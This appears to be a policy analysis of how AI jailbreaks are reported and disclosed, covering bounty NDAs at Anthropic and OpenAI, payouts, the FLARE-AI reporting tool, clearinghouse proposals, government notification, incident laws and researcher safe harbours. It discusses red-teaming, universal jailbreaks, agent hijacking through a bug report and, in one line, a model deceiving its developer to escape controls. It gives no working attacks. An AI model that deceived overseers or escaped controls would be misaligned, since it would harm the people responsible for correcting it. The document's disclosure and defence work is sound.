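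Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says Anthropic made the change because if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. A 90-day wait made sense when people could expect a flaw to stay private for months, but Anthropic no longer expects that. It gives no figures, but if it is right, the 2017 estimates that outsiders rediscover 6% to 20% of secret software flaws within a year are out of date.

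Maintainers may struggle with the new deadlines. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 (about 12%) of the 5,087 vulnerabilities it had identified in 680 open-source projects. Maintainers may not have received some of the others yet, because Anthropic agrees on a pace with them before sending large numbers of reports. Anthropic has also let some serious reports run past its own 90-day deadline, and is now giving those maintainers 30 more days.

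OpenAI sets no deadline. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) calls this choice "developer-friendly", on the grounds that AI will find more complex bugs that take longer to resolve. A year and a half later, Anthropic drew almost the opposite conclusion from the same trend. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires the vendor's consent for publication in most cases. But OpenAI may publish without consent if, for example, the vendor has not acted diligently or publication is in the public interest. It may also tell public bodies such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

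The companies also differ on fixes. Anthropic includes a candidate patch when it has the source code and its tools produce one. OpenAI's reports typically cover the impact, the affected versions and the steps to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic's practice thus comes close to the most demanding version of the disclosure norm. An outsider testing Anthropic's classifiers could not meet that version.

### Whether the difference is justified

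Anthropic's biology bounty has stricter terms than its other programmes for reporting flaws. For ordinary security flaws, its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* supports the right to publish, and Anthropic promises never to restrict reports about similar flaws in other services. The cyber jailbreak programme has similar terms. Even for ordinary flaws, though, researchers have to wait for written notice from Anthropic before they publish. Anthropic has no deadline for giving that notice, but it gives maintainers 30 or 45 days when it reports flaws to them.

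Some companies that do not build large models also ask for more notice than they give. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, gives other vendors 60 days before it publishes. Its *Responsible disclosure policy* requires people who find flaws in HiddenLayer's own products to give the company at least 90 days' notice.

Part of the difference is reasonable. Users of a hosted model have no patch to install, and a jailbreak that a company has blocked may work again after a few changes. Both are good reasons to keep a jailbreak's method secret for longer.

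They do not justify keeping everything secret. If a company took four months to block a universal jailbreak, a participant who revealed only that fact two years later would give attackers almost no help, but would still break the biology bounty's rules.

Anthropic's point about rediscovery also applies to its own models, though probably less strongly. FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, so jailbreaks of the best-defended models may still be hard to find. A stronger attacking model could make them easier to find, as stronger models did with software flaws.

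OpenAI is more consistent than Anthropic, since it prefers privacy both when it reports flaws and when it receives reports. But it allows itself an exception when a vendor does nothing, and its biology participants have no obvious equivalent. OpenAI also generally stays out of bug bounties when it reports flaws. It doesn't explain why, but joining one would often mean accepting someone else's confidentiality terms.

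### The case for secrecy in biology

The case for strict confidentiality is strongest in biology, because a transcript that proves a jailbreak could spread the information the safeguards are meant to contain. The test questions may also be sensitive, since they show what experts think an attacker most needs to know.

There are also reasonable arguments for the clause about resolved jailbreaks. Attackers can use a "resolved" technique as a good starting point for the next attack, and it may still work on another company's model. The public also couldn't do much with the details.

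Anthropic also gives participants its test questions and free access to a copy of its latest model with the live classifiers, which outsiders don't get. In return, participants agree to confidentiality, which is easier to enforce by contract than by custom. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the bounties' main critics here, accept that NDAs address a serious risk.

They object that the agreements go further than the risk requires. Anthropic grades submissions by its "sole criteria and discretion", and the participants who could dispute a grade have promised not to do so in public. Outsiders cannot learn how many universal jailbreaks participants have found or how long each one worked. A company could leave a finding unfixed for a year, and the only outsider who knew would be contractually barred from disclosing it.

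Confidentiality terms may also keep a warning from reaching other developers. If a jailbreak found on Claude works on Gemini, the finder cannot tell Google without Anthropic's permission, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the position under both companies' NDAs legally ambiguous. Anthropic's terms let it share the submission, so Anthropic can still warn Google, but the finder cannot make sure that it does.

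The third objection is that strict terms drive finders elsewhere. Many already post their jailbreaks on X. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 round, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News were largely critical, and one wrote that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, doubts that anyone should sign one to tell a company what is wrong with it, particularly when the company may not pay. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

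There is little evidence for this. Forum comments don't show how many skilled people decided not to apply, and nobody in the dispute has given a figure for how many jailbreaks were sold. But an NDA plausibly restrains mainly careful people, since someone who never applied hasn't signed one and can post the same jailbreak at any time.

Anthropic has a public form for reporting universal biological jailbreaks, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem when they write that someone outside the bounty programs has nowhere to report a biological jailbreak safely. But the form's page doesn't mention payment, a reply or any right to publish, so a finder who uses it gets little in return.

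They also argue that Anthropic opened a freer channel for cyber jailbreaks because of outside pressure, not because those jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing supports this, since Anthropic launched the channel as Fable 5 came back online. Still, a company could reasonably treat biology more strictly than cyber even without pressure, because defenders can patch a software flaw once they know about it. That argument justifies different rules about methods and outputs, but not about telling another developer.

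### Narrower agreements

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping NDAs but limiting them to harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could still describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a reasonable period has passed. They could also notify governments and submit a jailbreak to every company whose models it affects. Developers would publish criteria for what counts as a severe jailbreak, detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and would ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.

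In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to run the process, but a company could adopt the narrower terms now by rewriting its contract.

Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, treats universal jailbreaks and the most serious biological and cyber weaknesses like security vulnerabilities. It tells the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days, unless the two agree on a longer period and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw. It can withhold details that would help somebody make a dangerous material, especially for open-weight models that nobody can patch.

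The policy dates from August 2026, so it has had little testing. Any binding NDA that Transluce has signed also overrides it, so a developer can still impose strict terms in exchange for access.

Anthropic has loosened confidentiality before. Partners in Project Glasswing had asked for confidentiality because they did not want to become targets. Techzine reports that Anthropic later changed their agreements to let them share findings with other companies, regulators, the media and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure. The precedent is only partial because those findings concern software that someone can patch, but it shows that Anthropic can change such agreements while a programme is running.

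The weakest part of the proposal is the permission to describe a jailbreak "at a high level". A capable model may be able to rebuild some attacks from a short summary, and a fixed period could run out before the company has blocked the technique. Releasing different facts at different times would be safer. After 60 days, for example, the finder could reveal that a universal jailbreak existed, which model it affected and whether the company had responded. This would give the public an early outside check and give attackers very little help. The finder could withhold the class of technique until a mitigation had held up against variants.

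Companies may resist the exception for governments, given what happened to Fable 5 after Amazon went to US officials. But a finder who believes a company is failing to act on a dangerous biological jailbreak needs somebody to tell, and a government can receive the details without publishing them.

### What the rewards encourage

Bounties for biological jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in 2024, then $25,000 in the round described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and now offers $35,000. OpenAI went from $25,000 to $50,000. Better classifiers probably explain part of the increase, since companies have to offer more for a jailbreak that takes weeks to find than for one that takes an afternoon.

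OpenAI pays even more for the best conventional security reports. Pogorelec reports that it pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product and $100,000 for an exceptional one, or $172,000 with bonuses. The programme OpenAI opened in March 2026 pays at most $7,500 for reports about agents and other safety problems, according to the journalist Quinn. An attack that hijacks an agent and steals data could arguably belong in either programme, so the finder has a strong reason to present it as a security vulnerability.

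0DIN also lists a higher price for extracting a model's weights ($15,000) than for a jailbreak ($500 to $1,000), and for many models it refuses jailbreaks about illegal drugs. The ten flaws in its *Public Disclosures* are all jailbreaks that it rated low, although five scored 100. This sample is skewed, because 0DIN publishes model flaws only once they have stopped mattering, and more serious ones may still be awaiting publication. But researchers are unlikely to spend weeks attacking a well-defended model for $500.

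Bounties can buy a company a lot of testing for little money. In Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025, 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams shared $55,000, which averages about $160 per participant, though nearly all participants received nothing.

Who bears this risk depends on the rules for duplicates. In OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round, the full $25,000 went only to the first person to answer all five questions with one jailbreak. Suppose ten equally skilled people each spend 100 hours on such a prize and one of them wins. The average return is $25 an hour, but nine of them earn nothing unless OpenAI gives them a smaller award for partial success.

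Paying only the first finder encourages people to report quickly, which is useful when the jailbreak is dangerous. It also discourages them from sharing findings with each other and leaves later finders with no financial reason to report. Later reports are still valuable, because if three people independently find the same jailbreak in a week, attackers can probably find it too, and the company should respond faster.

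0DIN pays for some duplicate reports. If two people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days, they split the bounty, with extra for the better report. For a low-severity flaw, the first finder gets the full amount, the second gets half, the third gets a fifth and later ones share only the credit. On a $500 low-severity flaw, 0DIN would pay $850 in total and learn that at least three people had found it. These payments stop if somebody has already told the vendor, so a finder who goes to the vendor first, as the disclosure norm recommends, could lose the money.

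Rewards can also affect how useful a report is. OpenAI now multiplies the bounty for high-quality security reports, and says a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers isolate the bug and develop a fix. Anthropic's ordinary security bounty pays once for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. That stops people from collecting a separate bounty for each variant, but someone who works out the common cause earns no more than someone who reports only one of the vulnerabilities.

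Many finders care about credit as much as money. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* page ranks contributors by number of submissions and by a "quality ratio", presumably the share of their reports that 0DIN accepts. The most prolific contributor has 157 submissions and a ratio of 72%. The quality ranking gives contributors less reason to submit large numbers of poor reports. 0DIN also sells products built from the reports, including sets of test attacks, so its customers may be able to test for a weakness before the public hears about it.

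Participants in the biology bounties can get paid but can hardly get credit. They may list Anthropic's programme on a CV but not their findings, which makes it a poor choice for an academic who needs publications. The cyber programme for Fable 5 offers credit but no money, so it will suit people who already have a salary and want a reputation. Anthropic has no paid channel for someone who finds a serious cyber jailbreak and needs the income, and a buyer who wants to use the jailbreak would not insist on coordinating publication.

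## Telling everyone who can act on a report

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is harder to report than one that works on a single model. If the finder tells only one company, attackers can still use the technique on the others, and that company may not warn its competitors. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with each other, even when their models could plausibly have the same weakness. Some confidentiality agreements also stop the finder from warning the other companies.

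A company that fixes its own model and then publishes the details can put other companies' models at greater risk. If a technique works on three companies' models but only one company is told, that company might block it and publish an explanation three weeks later. The other two would then learn of the technique on the same day as attackers.

The companies therefore need to agree on when to announce the technique, but they don't have to release their fixes together. Attackers can often find a software flaw by comparing a vendor's patched code with the old version, but a company that hosts its own model can update a classifier without showing anyone the change. It can protect its users immediately and keep quiet about the technique until the other companies have fixes in place.

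The embargo needs an end date, because otherwise the slowest company can delay publication indefinitely. Telling more companies makes a leak more likely. If, hypothetically, each of twelve companies had an independent 2% chance of leaking the technique during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%. This risk is a reason to share the details only with companies whose models are vulnerable.

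### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents, and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53. These are some of the systems, along with FLARE-AI, the tool the team built in response:

| System | Reports accepted about | Fields (required) | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports |
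|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security form | OpenAI | 7 (4) | No | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | Google | 10–12 (8–9) | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 23–29 (13) | Yes | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a database of attacks on AI | Any system | 53 (15) | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Any system | 19 (7) | Yes | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | 17–30 (6) | Yes | Yes |

Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. Eight had some process for coordinating with other organisations, but that count includes the security forms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a company that has a process for sharing reports may not use it to warn competitors about jailbreaks.

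Finders told the researchers that long reporting forms would put them off, but developers wanted more detail because the same model can behave differently on the company's website, through its programming interface or inside another company's product. Most forms had a field only for the model's name or left the finder to put the rest in a free-text box. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms included a question about whether the flaw was already public or soon would be, although coordinators said they needed this to decide which reports were urgent.

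A careful finder may have to fill in many of these forms. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Many researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer AI researchers knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC.

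### One report through FLARE-AI

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' chatbots. In FLARE-AI, the researcher first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool rejects the report and directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next.

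The researcher names the affected models, describes the flaw and can add steps to reproduce it, evidence and publication plans. FLARE-AI turns this into a standard file that other organisations' software can read, and by default it keeps no copy. It then suggests recipients, such as the three developers and CERT/CC, and the researcher chooses among them.

A report to CERT/CC goes into VINCE, its online system for handling cases. Specialists from CERT/CC and a related AI security team review the report. If they think it warrants coordination, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. Carnegie Mellon University, which hosts CERT/CC, says the team can also issue CVE identifiers and publish notices. VINCE puts the finder and all the vendors in a shared case, which CERT/CC considers faster than having a coordinator relay messages between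 them.

A finder can stay anonymous in VINCE by using an unidentifiable name and email address. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that anonymity limits how much the finder can take part in the discussion. If a finder does give contact information, CERT/CC passes it to vendors unless asked not to, according to its *Vulnerability Reporting Form*.

FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind of flaw, but the organizations it sends them to may not. Longpre and colleagues list vulnerabilities as CERT/CC's scope, and a jailbreak often doesn't meet the usual definition of a vulnerability. CERT/CC has stretched its scope before, when it published a notice about a weakness in all classifiers trained by the standard method. It will probably accept a report of an agent exploit that leaks data, but it is less clear whether it would coordinate the response to a biology jailbreak.

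Much of this was still a demonstration when FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026. The tool could produce a report and a list of suitable recipients, but it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. Researchers had to download the report and send it to any others themselves. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still called the project early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to take part. Longpre and colleagues leave measuring whether the tool leads to more reports or quicker fixes to future work.

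On 17 September, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which had paid for VINCE, launched a replacement called VINCE-NT that it hosts itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). CERT/CC said it would keep the old portal open, but since 17 November anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use the new one. FLARE-AI was supposed to save finders from filing duplicate reports, but its developers built their connection for the old system. Unless they have updated it, a finder who wants both CISA and CERT/CC to act now has to file two reports.

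### Sharing between companies

The companies could also warn each other directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it heavily for jailbreaks and mitigations, and to publish how much they use it.

The agreement lets a company give competitors full prompts without sending them through an outside body, and it lets engineers who have just built a defence explain it to people with the same problem. Anthropic has already done something similar, when it told competitors about many-shot jailbreaking before publishing it.

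Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens. A finder who reports a jailbreak to one member has no way to check that the others have heard about it. Developers outside the forum, some of which release open-weight models that anybody can download, may hear nothing. The company that receives a report could simply tell the finder, within a week or so, which other developers it has warned. The finder could then contact any that were left out.

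### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

A more ambitious idea is a single independent organisation that handles reports for everyone. In March 2025, Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to route standard reports to those affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version would do more than route them. It would:

- accept reports all year from people whose identity it has checked;
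- grade each jailbreak against a standard built with input from the leading developers, using outside specialists to check the most serious model outputs;
- tell all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo; and
- pay and credit the finder once the embargo ends, and publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the company took to fix them.

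A clearinghouse would stop companies from grading their own failures and from keeping findings secret indefinitely. Its published figures might matter most. It couldn't force a company to respond to reports, but it could show how long each developer takes to block a serious jailbreak, such as four days for one and four months for another.

Funding is harder to arrange. Under the proposal, participating developers would fund the bounties, but it does not specify who would pay the staff. If developers also covered the running costs, the clearinghouse would depend on the companies it grades. Charging developers for each valid jailbreak would penalise those with the worst-defended models, but it would also give them a reason to stay out. A flat fee would be easier to accept, but careful companies would then subsidise careless ones. Companies that refused to pay would still have to receive warnings,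 since withholding them would endanger the public. A revenue-based fee fixed for several years would at least make it difficult for a company to cut funding after a bad grade.

Government funding would also create dependence. CERT/CC relies on CISA's sponsorship, and CISA has just moved its own cases to a system it controls.

The clearinghouse would also have to decide who may see dangerous material. Someone grading a biology jailbreak has to judge whether the model's answers would help an attacker, but the engineers building the mitigation mainly need the prompts. The clearinghouse could therefore send the answers to two or three vetted specialists, the prompts to the affected developers, and only a description and severity rating to most government bodies. Child-safety experts suggested a similar split to FLARE-AI's developers, in which the evidence would go to the authorities and a report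 without it would go through the ordinary channel.

FLARE-AI has no equivalent branch for weapons. Its opening questions single out only child sexual abuse material, so a researcher could paste a detailed answer about a pathogen into the form and select a dozen recipients. The design includes access controls that would give developers the full details and incident databases only public information, but the form should still tell people to leave such answers out.

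A leak could do serious damage. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that gathering flaws in one place creates a target for attackers, and they reduce the risk by not storing reports centrally. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse couldn't avoid central storage, because it would need records for grading. They suggest it could also host shared collections of jailbreaks for training classifiers. Anyone who stole such a collection might get working attacks on every major model at once.

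Companies that host their models could block the stolen prompts within hours if they had prepared for this. Altered versions might still get through, and nobody could block even the exact prompts on private copies of an open-weight model. The clearinghouse could limit the damage by deleting dangerous answers as soon as it had graded them and giving each company only the prompts that work on its models. Classifiers would then be trained on fewer examples, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff while a jailbreak is unfixed.

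A clearinghouse would do well to start with only universal jailbreaks in biology and cyberattacks. By combining known techniques, FAR.AI found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four models it tested, and a clearinghouse that graded every combination separately would soon be overwhelmed. It should accept reports of techniques and treat prompts as examples of them.

### What the UK agencies recommend

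The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute published principles in September 2025 for programmes that collect safeguard bypasses. They distinguish bounty programmes from disclosure programmes, and drew partly on AISI's work judging a public contest in attacking AI agents, according to Professional Security. Infosecurity Magazine summarises their advice:

- The scope should be clear enough for participants to know what counts as success.
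- The company should review its safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders.
- Staff should be able to track and reproduce reports easily, for example by giving each one a unique ID and providing tools to copy and share conversations.

A company can save a lot of work by fixing known weaknesses before it launches a programme. If an easy jailbreak is still open at launch, hundreds of people may report it, and staff will spend their time closing duplicates. Saved conversations also help, because staff can see what happened even if the prompt doesn't work when they try it.

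The two agencies warn that sorting and managing reports could be expensive, and that a company needs good basic security before it starts. They add that a programme does not automatically make a model safer. They leave several questions open, including how public a programme should be and how to judge a bypass without knowing where the model will be deployed.

Suppose a jailbreak programme received 10,000 reports a year, about as many as Meta's bounty did in 2024, and 600 were valid. If each report took two hours to check, the work would occupy about 11 full-time staff and take roughly 33 hours for each valid report. Jailbreaks that succeed only occasionally would take longer to check.

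AI has made this problem worse for ordinary software. At a CVE conference in July 2026, people who handle vulnerability reports said their workloads had risen sharply and that automation had brought only limited relief (CVE Program, *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026*, 2026).

Shared reporting could reduce this work or multiply it. A clearinghouse that checks a jailbreak once and sends the result to ten companies saves nine checks, but a tool that sends them all an unchecked report may waste ten people's time instead of one's. Security researchers warned FLARE-AI's developers that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested detecting reports with similar meanings as well as exact copies. Such a filter would be most useful before reports are sent out.

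Small companies may be unable to run their own disclosure programme. In July 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from other countries advised software makers that an outside coordinator can supplement or replace an in-house programme, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026). That could help the many AI companies with no reporting channel, provided they tell finders which coordinator to use.

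### What governments hear about

After the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline, Anthropic promised in June 2026 to notify the appropriate officials when somebody identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse. It will also give the government the new safeguards it builds in response to test independently, and will show officials its threat reports before publishing them. It is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

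The promise is useful because officials who hear about a jailbreak from someone else, as they did from Amazon, would also have the developer's assessment. But Anthropic did not define "significant" or set a deadline. It could do both, for example, by promising to report any jailbreak rated high or critical on its own severity scale within two days of confirming the rating.

Anthropic also promised to join a clearinghouse that President Trump had ordered on 2 June in Executive Order 14409. The order required the Treasury to set it up with other agencies, including CISA and the NSA, and in voluntary collaboration with industry, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle.

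Gold Eagle's main purpose is to coordinate the use of AI to find and fix flaws in ordinary software, especially open-source software, so it is not the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want, despite the similar name. Cybersecurity Dive reports that anyone can submit a vulnerability through VINCE. An agent exploit might qualify, but a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon probably wouldn't.

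Gold Eagle offers some evidence about how well a government clearinghouse might work. CISA built a tool for it that spots duplicate reports and helps to validate them (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*), and a jailbreak clearinghouse would need something similar. Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but cannot order companies to make them. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data (SC Media, 2026, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*). Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* thought that the government had oversold Gold Eagle but that it could help organisations decide what to repair first.

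The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, warns in a policy brief (FDD, 2026) that companies will hesitate to share flaws if doing so exposes them to lawsuits, competition law or bad publicity. Foreign developers have another reason to be cautious, because the NSA, which has a role in the clearinghouse, also breaks into foreign computer systems.

### Reports of flaws and reports of incidents

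Legal duties to inform governments mostly concern incidents. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, and an incident as an event that has led to harm, loss or a policy violation. In the Cline case, the flaw was that a stranger could hijack the company's agent through a bug report. The incident occurred when somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of the software.

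It can be hard to tell a harmful incident from a security test. The FLARE-AI paper includes a sample report about a researcher who extracted part of a commercial model's weights through its public interface. The paper marks this as a real-world incident that has caused harm. The company did lose confidential information, but many people would call the extraction a successful security test.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law lists involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to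 escape its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A universal jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone misuses it fits none of these categories.

The EU's AI Act also focuses on harm. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include those that lead to a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for the AI Office, so a company that receives a report through the tool still has to make any legally required report itself.

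The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to a duty to report flaws. Since September 2026, makers of software and connected devices have had to warn the authorities about a vulnerability in a product, but only if attackers are exploiting it. They have 24 hours from when they learn of the exploitation. The duty could apply to a coding agent that people install on their computers, but it is less likely to cover a chatbot that people use only through a website.

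These laws therefore don't clearly require a company to tell a government about a biology jailbreak before anyone has used it, when a warning would be most valuable. The company may not have to report it until someone has been hurt. Requiring companies to report every jailbreak would overwhelm officials with trivial ones and discourage companies from looking for jailbreaks. A narrower law could require companies to report only universal jailbreaks that give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction. It could set a deadline of a few days and include a promise that officials will keep the method secret.

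Companies should also search their records whenever they receive a serious report. If somebody has used the technique to cause harm, the report concerns an incident as well as a flaw, and a legal deadline may already be running.

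## Legal protection for researchers and liability for companies

People who report a jailbreak often have to admit that they broke the company's rules to find it. Depending on what they did and where they live, they may also have broken the law. Companies also worry about liability, because someone harmed by a model could use an earlier report as evidence against its developer.

### What a researcher risks

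If companies penalize researchers, they will most likely close their accounts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that probing a model for harmful output violates developers' usage policies. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) accuse AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws.

The threat of a ban also affects which models people study. Research by Longpre and others, quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), found that independent evaluators concentrate on Meta's open models, which they can download and attack without risking an account ban. Commercial models with strong safeguards therefore probably get less outside testing than they should.

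Computer misuse laws generally prohibit access to a computer without authorisation. It is unclear whether this covers jailbreaks, because customers are allowed to send prompts but the company has forbidden prompts of this kind. The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges under the act for good-faith security research. This is a policy for prosecutors, so a later administration could withdraw it, and it does not stop a company from suing.

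The policy is also limited to security research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that existing protections may not cover tests for problems such as discrimination or toxic output. Companies are reluctant to treat jailbreaks as security flaws, which could make it harder for people who find them to claim the protection given to security researchers.

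Copyright law is less of a threat to researchers than it first appears. Section 1201 of America's Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. The Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and in October 2024 it refused one for research into the trustworthiness of AI systems. It concluded that the research was unlikely to violate section 1201, and that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own online services, which an exemption would not change. An official quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) said that the refusal was not a judgement on the research.

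The Copyright Office's refusal to grant an exemption helped researchers in some ways. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the office made clear that section 1201 does not cover using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, or getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. But without an exemption, someone who breaks encryption to study a model for reasons other than security may be liable. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

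Some material can be illegal to possess for any purpose, such as child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, which FLARE-AI does not accept. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and credited only the AI Incident Database with giving guidance on this, although Google directs researchers to its form for illegal content. Companies cannot waive these laws. A researcher who suspects that an image generator can produce such material should not test this by generating an image. It is safer to report the suspicion and leave the test to an organisation with legal authority to handle the material.

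### What a safe harbour promises

A company can remove some of these risks by publishing a safe harbour. Anthropic's security bounty on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes, has a typical one. In the May 2026 version, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research or disclosure if the researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow its rules. It does not promise to keep the researcher's account open, and its promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies.

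To qualify for protection from a lawsuit, the researcher must test only to find and report flaws, exploit them no further than necessary to prove that they exist, keep none of the data, and comply with all applicable laws. Researchers most need this protection when it is unclear whether a test broke a computer misuse law, but the last condition then makes it unclear whether they qualify.

Reports must also be "unconditional". A researcher who reports a flaw and says they will publish in 60 days has arguably attached a condition, although Anthropic sets similar deadlines when it reports flaws to others. A researcher who stops waiting for Anthropic's written confirmation and publishes could also lose the protection.

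Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* recommends against letting the company decide alone. It advises companies and researchers to try to agree and, if they can't, to refer to common practice in security research. It also says a company should not withdraw legal protection retroactively. HackerOne's approach is fairer, because a company embarrassed by a report is badly placed to judge the sender's motives.

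Anthropic invites reports of jailbreaks, but it is doubtful whether its clause covers the testing needed to produce them. The clause applies to people who research and disclose "vulnerabilities", and the bounty excludes jailbreaks, although Anthropic asks people to report them by email with enough detail to replicate them. Anthropic's general disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, has almost the same safe harbour. It excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the vulnerabilities it covers, but it also welcomes reports of jailbreaks.

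Anthropic seems unlikely to sue someone for finding a jailbreak it had asked to hear about, because doing so would make it look foolish. But a cautious researcher, or a university's lawyers, might want a firmer assurance. Anthropic could give one by adding a sentence that extends the safe harbour to anyone who reports a jailbreak to the address it provides.

Many companies don't promise researchers legal protection. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the vendor policies that mention AI and in 18% of the others. Companies with such a clause make up only about a fifth of the 264 they studied. The 67% overstates the protection for people who find jailbreaks, because policies that mention jailbreaks usually exclude them. About a third of the policies that don't mention AI require researchers to comply with the law, and three quarters of these don't specify which laws.

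In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a separate safe harbour for AI research that covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against it, and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. The promise applies only to systems the company owns or controls, so a researcher who also tests a jailbreak on a competitor's model would need the same promise from the competitor.

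Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research, whereas its older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI version does not change what a company's programme accepts or pays for, so a company could protect people who test for jailbreaks without paying for every jailbreak they find. This addresses the worry that legal protection would bring a flood of claims for payment.

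### Reforms in Britain and the EU

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to computer material a crime, and security researchers have campaigned for years for a defence. One objection is that nobody can define good faith. The CyberUp Campaign's *The question of defining ‘good faith security research’* (2021) answered it by asking six public bodies how they judged researchers who reported flaws to them. Four principles emerged from the replies:

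- The researcher intends to improve security.
- The researcher does no more than prove that the problem exists.
- The researcher reports it promptly and doesn't exploit it or disclose it elsewhere.
- The research damages no system and exposes no data.

These principles have no legal standing, and one of the six bodies sent only the dictionary definition of good faith. The second principle is also hard to apply to jailbreaks. One successful login can prove that a system is open to intruders, but a jailbreak is universal only if it works on many harmful requests, so the finder may have to obtain many harmful answers to prove that it is universal.

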